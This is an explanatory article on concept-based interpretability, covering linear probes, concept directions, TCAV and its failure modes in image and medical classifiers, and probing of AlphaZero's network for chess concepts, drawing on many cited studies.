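# Concept-Based Explanation of Neural Networks with Linear Probes and Concept Directions

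## Linear probes, concept directions and how they are computed

Concept-based explanation methods describe what a trained neural network has learned in terms people already use, such as stripes, a threatened queen or a false statement. A researcher collects examples with and without the concept, runs both sets through the network, and looks for a consistent difference in the values the network computes before its output. This difference often amounts to a shift in one direction. The researcher can then measure how far any new input lies along that direction, or shift the network's internal values along it and observe what changes. Researchers have applied these methods to image classifiers, chess programs and large language models, usually after training.

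### Layers, activations and activation space

A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list that one layer produces for one input is an activation, and each number in it belongs to one neuron. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. The last block of layers before the classification produces 2,048 small grids of numbers. Averaging each grid gives a list of 2,048 numbers that represents the picture.

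A list of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of 2,048 activations is a point in a space with 2,048 axes, called activation space. Nobody can picture this space, but distances, angles and averages work there as they do on paper. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a space where inputs with similar patterns lie close together and each point has a position along thousands of directions.

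Older explanation methods used only the network's existing units, such as input pixels. A saliency map, for instance, marks each pixel of a picture by how strongly a small change in it would alter the output. But the importance of a single pixel usually means little to a viewer, as Li points out in *Detecting Concepts*, so the viewer has to guess the concept from the pattern of marked pixels. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested how well people do this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They trained classifiers on pictures with captions written into them, then tested each network on pictures without captions to determine whether it relied on the picture or the caption. They showed two kinds of saliency map to 50 people, who correctly judged which mattered more only 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%. People were highly confident about as often when they were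 wrong as when they were right.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, reports that a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. One hypothesis in the survey is that this happens because networks encode more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts must share neurons. If this is right, a concept is a pattern across many neurons, and the simplest such pattern is a direction in activation space.

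### The linear probe

A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding one. For a concept that is either present or absent, its formula is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the number b shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, with 0 mapped to 0.5. The result p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the concept is present. The points where w·h + b equals zero form a flat boundary perpendicular to w, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more.

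Training the probe means adjusting w and b until the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. The network's own weights stay frozen. To predict a quantity, such as a count of chess pieces, the researcher drops the sigmoid, which leaves an ordinary linear regression. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, distinguishes the network's training data from the probe's, because the two can have different labels. For example, a researcher can probe a sentiment classifier for nouns and verbs, which it was never trained to label.

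Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed fitting such a probe to each layer of a network. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once without disturbing anything. Their probes predicted the network's own output classes. On ResNet-50, which sorts images into 1,000 classes, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of the validation images. The error was 94% after the first block of layers, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It fell at every block but one, where it rose by one point. Linear separability, the degree to which a flat boundary can divide the classes, therefore increased at almost every block.

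A layer cannot add information about the picture that the previous layer lacked, but it can change the form of that information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of hexadecimal code for the same image. The code contains more information, but nobody could read it quickly enough to escape the lion.

Their rule about depth should not be generalised to all concepts. They probed for the classes the network was trained to output, and its final step is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes the last layer towards making those classes linearly separable. Kim and colleagues found that probes detected colours accurately throughout an image network, while accuracy for objects rose in the later layers. In language models, probes usually work best in the middle layers. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*,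 cite work on six properties, including refusal and truthfulness, in which probes did best at the fifteenth of a model's 28 layers. They list the reason as an open problem, and in practice researchers try many layers.

This takes little compute. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best, and the network has to process each example only once. When Alain and Bengio saved the activations of ResNet-50 to disk, they could train on about 6,000 examples a second, compared with 100 when they reran the network each time. Storage can be a problem, because some early layers of an image network produce millions of numbers per picture, and the probe then needs more storage than the network. Alain and Bengio reduced the size by averaging over the picture or by keeping a random subset of the numbers.

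### Two recipes for a concept direction

The weight vector w of a trained linear probe gives the concept direction. It is perpendicular to the probe's decision boundary and points toward the side where the concept is present. Dividing w by its length gives a unit vector with the same direction. Kim and colleagues named this vector a concept activation vector (CAV) and used it to test how much a network's prediction of a class such as "zebra" depends on a concept such as stripes.

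The other method, the difference of means, needs no classifier. It subtracts the average activation of the examples without the concept from the average activation of the examples with it.

In a layer with only two neurons, two examples with the concept might produce the activations (2,1) and (3,1), and two examples without it (0,1) and (1,1). The averages are (2.5,1) and (0.5,1), so the difference of means is (2,0). This direction runs along the first axis because the second neuron's activation is 1 in all four examples. A threshold halfway between the two averages, at 1.5 on the first coordinate, gives a yes-or-no answer. A new activation of (1.8,4) is above the threshold, so it is classified as having the concept. Written as a probe, the same rule has w = (2,0) and b = −3. For the new activation, it gives 3.6 − 3 = 0.6, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of about 0.65. A support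 vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the groups, finds the same w and b from these four points.

All four examples have a 1 in the coordinate where the new activation has a 4. They therefore give no evidence about what a 4 there means, and the classification is correct only if we assume it means nothing. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, so a few hundred examples leave most of that space unsampled.

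*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi et al., 2026) treats both the classifier and the difference of means as standard ways to compute concept directions in language models. On real activations the two methods can give different directions, because a classifier weights whatever helps to separate the groups, while the difference of means includes every way in which the groups differ on average. Projecting an activation onto either direction measures the concept. Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model runs, to try to change the model's behaviour.

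### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this presupposes that concepts correspond to directions in the first place. An early hint came from word vectors, the lists of numbers with which language software represents words. In 2013 researchers noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if the space contained a direction for gender. The linear representation hypothesis generalises the observation: networks encode many human concepts as directions in activation space. In symbols, an activation is approximately a weighted sum,

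h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where each v is the direction of one concept and each a is the strength of that concept in the input at hand.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists three properties that "linear" can refer to in this context: a simple probe can read the concept, adding a vector can steer the output, and activations are sums of directions. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

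In a strong version of the hypothesis, all concepts are linear. This version has counterexamples. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. In the weak version, only some concepts are linear. Lee and colleagues object that this version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can treat any counterexample as an exception. They propose that researchers state the claim for one concept, at one place in one model, on one dataset. The dataset matters because results can depend on it. GloVe word vectors, for example, reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

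The hypothesis also does not imply that a concept's direction coincides with a neuron, or that different concepts have perpendicular directions. Kim and colleagues note that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often yield vectors that are far from perpendicular. Above all, the hypothesis does not imply that a direction computed from a particular set of examples is the right one. Barez and colleagues call it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems to fit the evidence.

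### What an accurate probe proves

A researcher whose probe turns out to be accurate may want to conclude any of three things:

- that the concept can be read from the activations
- that the direction captures this concept and nothing else, which is the question of concept alignment
- that the network uses the direction in computing its output

High accuracy supports only the claim that the concept can be read, and even that needs checks.

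One way to check a probe is to test it on held-out data, which was not used in training. In 2,048 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate a hundred training pictures without error, even if they were labelled by coin toss. A probe trained on such random labels is only about 50% accurate on new pictures.

Sometimes held-out data are too similar to the training data for this to work. Words are the standard example. The same words recur in new sentences, so a probe that has memorised a label for each word will do well on them. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave every word one of 45 labels at random and trained probes to predict it from ELMo, an early language model. A probe can solve that task only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with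 one hidden layer, which makes it a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The second probe's near-perfect score on parts of speech therefore reveals little about ELMo. This is a strong argument for keeping probes linear, although the linear probe also memorised a lot. Random labels can give a much clearer result when there are no recurring words to memorise. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) scored at least 99.97% on the true labels and stayed within 0.2 points of 50% on shuffled ones.

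A probe's accuracy can also be compared with that of a probe trained on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio found that on handwritten digits, layers with random weights cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a probe can detect a concept even if the network hasn't learned it. Low accuracy does not prove that a concept is absent, because the network may encode it nonlinearly.

None of these checks tests alignment. Suppose every striped object in a collection was photographed outdoors and everything else indoors. A probe could then score 99% by detecting daylight. It would keep that score on held-out pictures from the same collection, and with random labels it would fall to chance, as would a probe that detects stripes. Only pictures of striped things indoors or plain things outdoors could reveal that the probe was detecting daylight. Karlekar and colleagues observe that directions learned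 from one style of prompt or one dataset often fail on another, and they give two possible reasons. The direction may reflect something that merely accompanied the concept, or the model may encode the concept differently in the two settings. A failure to transfer does not by itself show which reason applies.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tests whether a probe can detect a concept that doesn't help a network do its task. It describes networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help them predict the answer. Yet a probe read the tense of new sentences from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on an equal amount of ordinary text. Much of this accuracy came from the ready-made word vectors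 with which the networks started. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to about 63%, which was still above the 50% expected from guessing and nearly the same for both kinds of training. The probe had a hidden layer, so a linear probe might have scored lower, but the argument depends on how similar the accuracy was after the two kinds of training, not on how high it was.

To test whether a network uses a concept direction, a researcher has to add the direction to the activations or remove it, then check whether the output changes as expected for that concept. Barez and colleagues warn that an unchanged output is inconclusive, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

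## Testing an image classifier for stripes with concept vectors

A network may encode stripes in its activations without using them to recognise zebras. Kim and colleagues devised concept activation vectors (CAVs) for a method called Testing with CAVs (TCAV), which measures how a classifier's zebra output changes when the activation moves slightly in the stripes direction. TCAV works on a trained network without retraining it.

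### From example images to a score

For stripes and zebras, the procedure has five steps:

1. Collect images of striped things and a second set of random images. Neither set has to come from the network's training data.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. Its weight vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary, becomes the concept vector v once scaled to length 1.
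4. For each image in a set of zebra pictures, compute how fast the zebra output rises as the activation moves along v.
5. Count the share of zebra pictures for which it rises.

The output in step 4 is the logit, the raw score for a class before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Let h be the activation for image x, and F(h) the zebra logit that the remaining layers compute from it. The sensitivity of the logit to stripes is the directional derivative

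S(x) = lim (ε→0) [F(h + εv) − F(h)] / ε = ∇F(h)·v

The gradient ∇F(h) lists how fast the logit changes as each neuron's activation increases on its own. Standard software computes it in one backward pass through the network, so the researcher doesn't have to take any actual small steps. The TCAV score is then

TCAV score = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

In a layer with two neurons, suppose the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the test set has four zebra pictures:

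| Picture | Gradient | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.12 + 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.3 − 0.2 | 0.1 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. The fourth picture counts as much as the first, although its logit rises only a sixth as fast, so the score does not mean that stripes account for 75% of the decision. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could include the size of the sensitivities, but they chose the count because it is easy to interpret.

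### Ruling out meaningless vectors

A linear classifier trained on two sets of random images also produces a vector, which can be used to compute a score. To guard against such meaningless scores, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect if the direction has no consistent effect. They halve the significance threshold to correct for testing two hypotheses. An average significantly below 0.5 means the concept tends to lower the class output.

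At one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, dots had a high score for zebras, but the dots vectors at that layer failed the test. Among the vectors that passed, stripes were always the most important concept. But a statistically significant effect can still be tiny. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error over 500 runs is about 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5.

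For closely related concepts, the researcher can compute a relative concept vector by replacing the random images with examples of a competing concept. A classifier trained to distinguish brown hair from black hair gives a direction that measures which of the two an image resembles more. With three textures, the comparison set for stripes combines the dotted and meshed images. Kim and colleagues used relative vectors in many of their experiments.

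### Results on two image classifiers

Kim et al. applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, using concepts that included colours, textures, objects, gender and race. None of these concepts was among the networks' output classes. Many results matched common sense: red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Other results suggested biases, since the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" and one of the race concepts was relevant to "ping-pong ball". The race effect grew stronger in layers closer to the output, while texture affected the zebra class in earlier layers.

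A few example pictures of a concept were sometimes enough. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures of each concept from an image search engine, and TCAV ranked arms as the most important concept. This fits an earlier observation that pictures generated to activate a dumbbell neuron contained an arm holding the dumbbell.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" checks its concept vectors by sorting images by how similar their activations are to a vector. When pictures of stripes were sorted by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because the CEOs in the example images wore suits. The paper also uses activation maximisation, which starts from a random image and adjusts it until it strongly activates the vector.

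These checks rely on a person judging whether the result looks right. Kim and colleagues ran a stricter test on four networks trained on captioned pictures, using each network's accuracy without captions as an indication of how much it relied on the object itself. The networks classified zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and differed in how often a random word had replaced the correct caption during training. Kim and colleagues computed one concept vector from each class's images and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels.

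All four networks relied mainly on the image to recognise cabs, and TCAV gave the image concept a high score in each. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the image as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the image rose too. This is good evidence that TCAV can work, though captions and vegetables are much easier to tell apart than many concepts people want to test.

Fifty people interpreted saliency maps from two of these networks little better than chance. Whenever one type of map conveyed the right answer, the other type did not. The study shows a weakness of saliency maps, but Kim and colleagues did not test how well people understand TCAV scores.

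Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues later tested a different type of concept explanation, a weighted list of concepts, on 125 people (*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, 2023). Participants guessed which of four classes a network had predicted. They were right 64.8% of the time with lists of eight concepts and 60.0% with example images alone. Longer lists made them worse at spotting the concepts in a picture, and most preferred lists limited to 32 concepts or fewer.

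### Grading diabetic eye disease

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The levels run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). At level 4, the concepts that doctors use for diagnosis received high scores and an irrelevant concept received a low one. The network departed from the doctors' rules at level 1, where a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2 scored relatively high. This is consistent with the network often mistaking level 1 for level 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to put less emphasis on these aneurysms at level 1.

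Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, also studied the disease, using public data and six retinal abnormalities as concepts. For each abnormality, they used 45 images with it and 20 different sets of 45 images without it, and balanced the other abnormalities between the two groups. Most results agreed with the diagnostic criteria. Microaneurysms, small bulges in blood vessels, ranked first at level 1, and the growth of new vessels ranked first at level 4. Unexpectedly, the top concept at level 2 was IRMA, a vessel abnormality that doctors mainly associate with level 3. They inspected the data and found that several images labelled level 2 did contain IRMA.

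Storås and Sundgaard compared TCAV with concept bottleneck models, which are networks trained to predict the abnormalities first and then derive the grade from those predictions. The ordinary network, which they explained with TCAV after training, graded 81.2% of the combined test images correctly. The bottleneck models graded 71.9% correctly with four abnormalities and 24.8% with six, because few training images had labels for all six. The advantage of the bottleneck models is that a doctor can correct a wrongly predicted abnormality and get a new grade. Storås and Sundgaard concluded that TCAV currently offers the better compromise for this disease.

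Agreement with medical guidelines is encouraging but weak evidence that the scores describe the network correctly. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found plausible scores in a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, but decided not to trust them. Irregular features of moles scored high for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers. However, the linear classifiers behind the vectors were only 50–65% accurate with random images as the comparison set.

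Accuracy rose to 60–75% when Nicolson and colleagues compared each feature with images that lacked it. But the most similar vectors were then often those for opposite features, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, probably because they shared a comparison set. The vectors therefore did not seem to represent the features they were labeled with.

### Variation between runs

The choice of random images alone can change a score from, say, 0.7 in one run to 0.5 in the next, as Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) point out in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the variance of a concept vector falls in inverse proportion to the number of random images. Experiments with images, tables, text and combined image-text models agreed with this.

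The variance of the TCAV score, by contrast, often falls at first and then levels off. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to images with sensitivities close to zero. A tiny change in the vector can switch such a sensitivity from positive to negative, which changes the count of positive images by one no matter how precise the vector is. *α-TCAV* (2026) also attributes large variance to this all-or-nothing count.

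Averaging over several runs solves much of the problem, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. For a stable score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing a fixed supply of random images among several runs. For a stable vector, such as one used for steering, they recommend using as many images as possible in one run and computing a difference of means, which gave the least variation for the computing time.

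Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, also attribute much of the variation to the choice of linear classifier. They replaced the usual support vector machine with a formula that divides the covariance between activations and concept labels by the variance of the labels. For yes-or-no labels, this gives the same direction as the difference of means. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) also uses differences of means, with 500 runs, to test how landscape features such as roads influence a network's predictions of where species live.

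### Disagreement between layers

More runs do not help when results differ between layers. To study this, Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a set of synthetic images of simple shapes in which they controlled what defined each class. For the class "solid red squares", crosses had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at another, even though linear classifiers detected shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, results from a late layer suggested that stripes raised the outputs for tigers and leopards, while results from earlier layers suggested that stripes had no effect.

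They measured how common this is with a consistency score, which is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the effect, 0.5 if three out of four agree and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for the photographs. The layers split evenly in only 5.5% of cases for Elements and 2.1% for the photographs, but the score was 0.5 or less in 23% and 14% of cases. Most conclusions therefore hold across layers, but a researcher who tests only one layer can't tell which ones don't.

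The disagreement has a mathematical reason. Nicolson and colleagues proved that adding a vector at one layer can have exactly the same effect as adding a vector at a later layer only if the computation between the layers is linear, except for a part that repeats exactly along the first vector. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition. Nicolson and colleagues speculate that vectors from different layers represent different components of a concept, and recommend testing several layers.

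*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for removing the disagreement between layers. The method compresses the vectors from all layers to a common size, aligns them, merges them into one, and converts the result back into a vector for each layer. For dots and zebras in GoogLeNet, the standard deviation of the score across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019, and for stripes it fell from 0.185 to 0.042. But training penalised this variation directly, so the reduction isn't evidence that the merged vector represents the concept better. In another network, stripes and zigzags had the same average score for zebras after merging, 0.597, and in a third, zigzags scored higher than stripes.

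Aslam and colleagues propose using only the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. The zebra logit is usually a linear function of that layer's activations, F(h) = w·h + b, so its gradient is w for every picture. Every picture then has the same sensitivity, w·v, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The calculation takes very little compute, because a single dot product replaces a backward pass for every picture.

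They found that scores from the penultimate layer mostly agreed with those from the four layers before it, with agreement above 0.75, where agreement is 1 minus the average difference between scores. The scores could still differ by nearly 0.25 on average, which is about the gap between a score of 0.75 and the 0.5 that indicates no effect. Testing only the penultimate layer seems reasonable for a quick check of the last few layers, but it reveals little about earlier ones.

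### What else a vector can represent

A stable vector can still represent the wrong thing. In one version of Elements, only triangles could be red, though they also came in other colours. Red scored high for the class "striped triangles", although the class was not defined by colour. The network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it probably did not rely on red. The vector for red was similar to the vector for triangles, and its score included the effect of triangles. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes the same problem, in which a concept's score includes the contributions of correlated concepts.

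Entanglement also occurs between concepts that exclude each other. Each object in the Elements dataset has only one colour. The vector for red pointed partly away from the vectors for blue and green, so it also represented "not blue" and "not green". Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts before interpreting scores.

A concept vector can also encode position. If all the example images have stripes on the left, the vector represents stripes on the left. This can be useful for testing whether a network's output depends on position. For a network trained to recognise striped triangles only on the left of the picture, "striped left" had a high score, while the score for "striped right" often did not differ significantly from that of random vectors. The example images can also introduce a positional bias that goes unnoticed. In the melanoma classifier, the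 vector for dark image borders responded mainly to the top edge. Randomly flipping the example images made the linear classifier more accurate, but the vector remained lopsided.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much concept vectors depend on the source of the example images. They computed vectors for 32 concepts in a scene-recognition network, first with images from the ADE20k dataset and then with images from the Pascal dataset. Both sets of vectors detected their concepts well within their own dataset. Yet the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling" and −0.024 for "rock".

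One possible cause is that the datasets contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared vectors, not TCAV scores, and two different vectors can give the same score. Still, the difference makes it hard to claim that either vector is the network's direction for rocks. They advise choosing examples that resemble the network's training data, which is difficult because few large datasets have concept labels.

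Someone can also exploit this dependence. He and colleagues altered example images of dots so that their activations moved towards those of stripes. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the zebra class's score for dots rose from 0.52 to 0.96, although the network had not changed. When they used their merged vector instead, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

### Regions instead of directions

All these methods assume that a flat boundary can separate images with the concept from images without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) argue in *Concept Activation Regions* that there is no reason to expect this. Training pushes a network to separate tigers, zebras, lions and cows from one another, but not to place the two striped animals on the same side of a flat boundary. If the four groups sit at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras at opposite corners, a straight line can separate any one animal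 from the rest, but no straight line can separate the tigers and zebras from the lions and cows.

Their alternative is a classifier with a curved boundary, which classifies a new activation by how close it is to the examples. It assigns part of activation space to the concept. This part is called a concept activation region, and it can have several separate clusters. Because a region has no single direction, they replace the TCAV score with the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region. These classifiers were substantially more accurate than linear ones, especially in later layers.

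Crabbé and van der Schaar then compared both scores with the true share of each class's examples that contain the concept. The correlation was 1.00 for regions and 0.60 for TCAV on handwritten digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeat recordings, and 0.86 and 0.52 on photographs of birds. This comparison favours regions, because their score measures how often a concept is present in a class, while TCAV measures whether the concept raises the class output. Every zebra image could fall inside the stripes region even if stripes had no effect on the network's zebra output. Using regions therefore addresses the objection about flat boundaries, but it doesn't measure a concept's influence on the output, which Kim and colleagues designed TCAV to do.

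### Classifiers with known targets

The easiest way to test whether TCAV measures that influence correctly is to use networks whose purpose is known. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained 16 classifiers, each to detect one of four features that doctors use to assess moles. They paired the training images so that the two images in each pair differed strongly in the target feature and very little in six others, according to labels predicted by another network. A method that works should rank the target feature first.

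TCAV met their criterion for 11 of the 12 convolutional networks, the type on which Kim and colleagues developed it, but for none of the four vision transformers. When the same kind of melanoma classifier was trained twice from different random starting points, the concept rankings had an average correlation of only 0.318.

They also trained a classifier on shuffled melanoma labels, so that it had nothing real to learn about the disease. TCAV's largest effect on this network was 83% of the typical value for real melanoma classifiers, far above the 25% limit they had set in advance. This is probably because TCAV counts only whether each sensitivity is positive, so a network whose output barely changes can get the same score as one that responds strongly.

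Rahman and colleagues' own method changes the picture instead of the activation. An image generator produces versions of a mole with more or less of one feature, and they record how the classifier's output changes. The method identified the target in all 16 classifiers. It also exceeded the limit on the network with shuffled labels, at 47%, once they adjusted for that network's narrow range of outputs. Entanglement can affect generated pictures too. When they increased pigmentation, a separate network that detects the features measured a larger rise in a blue-whitish veil than in pigmentation.

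## Chess and Othello concepts in game-playing networks

Image classifiers learn from photographs that people have sorted into classes, so it is not very surprising that they encode some human concepts. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero is a harder test of whether networks learn such concepts. It started from random weights, learned chess by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human player without seeing a human game. If a probe finds king safety or a threatened queen in its activations, the network cannot have copied the concept from people.

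AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end. The search uses the network to examine many possible continuations before AlphaZero moves. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, probed only the network.

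### A probe for every layer and stage of training

People define image concepts by collecting examples, but they can define a chess concept by writing a short program that takes in a position and returns a number. For instance, the program for "bishop pair" returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. The program can then label as many positions as the researcher wants.

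The longer first version of the paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), lists 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that scores positions with hand-written rules. These include scores for material (the value of the pieces), mobility, king safety and threats, and the total score. McGrath and colleagues programmed another 116 concepts themselves, most of them more specific, such as whether a pawn is pinned to its king or whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen.

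They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on another 30,000, all taken from 100,000 human games. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, which left about 50,000 training positions for the rarest. Because they used the same human games throughout, a change in a probe's score had to come from the network rather than the positions.

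Each of the network's 20 layers produces an activation of 16,384 numbers, 256 for each square of the board. A probe with that many weights can easily overfit, so McGrath and colleagues used sparse probes. For a numerical concept with value c, training minimises

average of (w·h + b − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |b|)

The second term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero, so the probe can use only a small part of the activation. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. They scored these probes by

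r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always outputs the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is the accuracy rescaled in the same way, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 0.8.

They trained a separate probe for every concept at every layer, and repeated this for many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. With 209 concepts and 20 layers, each checkpoint needed more than 4,000 probes. Probing doesn't require retraining the network, but finding out when a concept appeared requires the checkpoints.

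### What the controls rule out

The first control is a probe on the raw input, the 7,616 numbers that encode where the pieces are now and where they were over the last few moves. These numbers already determine the value of nearly every concept. But if the same kind of probe, trained on the same positions and labels, does much better on the tenth layer than on the input, the layers in between must have made the concept easier to decode, and in that sense the network has computed it.

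A second control replaces the concept's values with random numbers. Probes trained to predict these numbers scored zero at every layer and checkpoint, so the probes could not fit arbitrary values to these positions. A third control uses the network before training, similar to Alain and Bengio's use of layers with random weights. For many concepts, probes on this untrained network scored low at every layer.

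The results for material show how much the first control depends on the probe. A probe could read each player's total piece value from the input and from every layer, even before training. It could predict the difference between the two totals only after training, and did so better in deeper layers. An unrestricted linear probe could have computed this difference from the input by subtracting one weighted sum from another. McGrath and colleagues attribute the low score to the sparsity penalty, which stops the probe from using enough of the input. Training therefore led the network to represent the difference in a few numbers.

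### Which concepts appeared, and when

Stockfish's total score combines all its other scores, and early in training the probes could barely predict it. Their r² began to rise substantially after 16,000 training steps, exceeded 0.75 by the tenth layer at 64,000 steps, and levelled off at around 128,000 of the million steps. McGrath and colleagues present results for the other scores only in plots. In many of these, r² is low until about 32,000 steps. After that point in training, it rises quickly over the first layers of the network and is flat after about the tenth. A second training run from a different random start gave very similar plots.

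For concepts such as check and the capture of a queen, the score rose gradually over the early layers, partly because each computation within a layer combines information only from neighbouring squares. It takes several layers to connect a bishop in one corner with a queen in the opposite one, so a probe on an early layer can detect only captures over short distances.

The score for "mate threat", whether the opponent could give checkmate if it were their turn, rose throughout the network. To encode this, the network must represent the result of an unplayed move. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network computes at least one move ahead without the search.

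Probes predicted other concepts less accurately in the later layers of well-trained networks, including Stockfish's scores for threats and for imbalance, which compares the types of pieces each side has. The network may use this information in a further computation and then discard it, or may encode it nonlinearly in the later layers. Either way, a researcher who probed only the last layer would have missed it.

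Probes recovered some concepts poorly at every layer. The number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as their bishop had a low score even at its peak, and a few concepts stayed near zero. A disproportionate number of the poorly recovered concepts involve pawns. AlphaZero may still represent them, because there are usually more pawns than other pieces and a sparse probe may not have enough nonzero weights to cover them all. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical network that marks a threatened queen on whichever square it stands. A sparse probe might use only the squares where queens are most often captured and miss the rest, even though the network contains all the information.

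McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish searches further during exchanges, so its score for a single position doesn't need to account for the next capture. AlphaZero's network does need to account for it, because AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange. The probe's errors therefore seem to reflect this difference between the two programs.

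### Whether AlphaZero uses these concepts

A concept that a probe can read from a network may not affect the network's output. As a partial test, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's value for a position from the concepts alone, using a weighted sum squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. When they used only the differences in piece counts, then after about 128,000 steps of AlphaZero's training the weights approached the values that beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

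With Stockfish's scores as inputs, material and space had significant weights after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility had significant weights after 8,000 steps. Their weights grew substantially from 32,000 steps, when probes also began to predict these concepts well. Imbalance had a weight near zero in the trained network, which is consistent with probes being unable to predict it from the last layer.

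Kramnik's assessment matches this order. He compared games between checkpoints before he saw the other results. The version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 in all 100 games, which he attributed to a better grasp of material. He saw king safety as the main difference between 32,000 and 64,000 steps.

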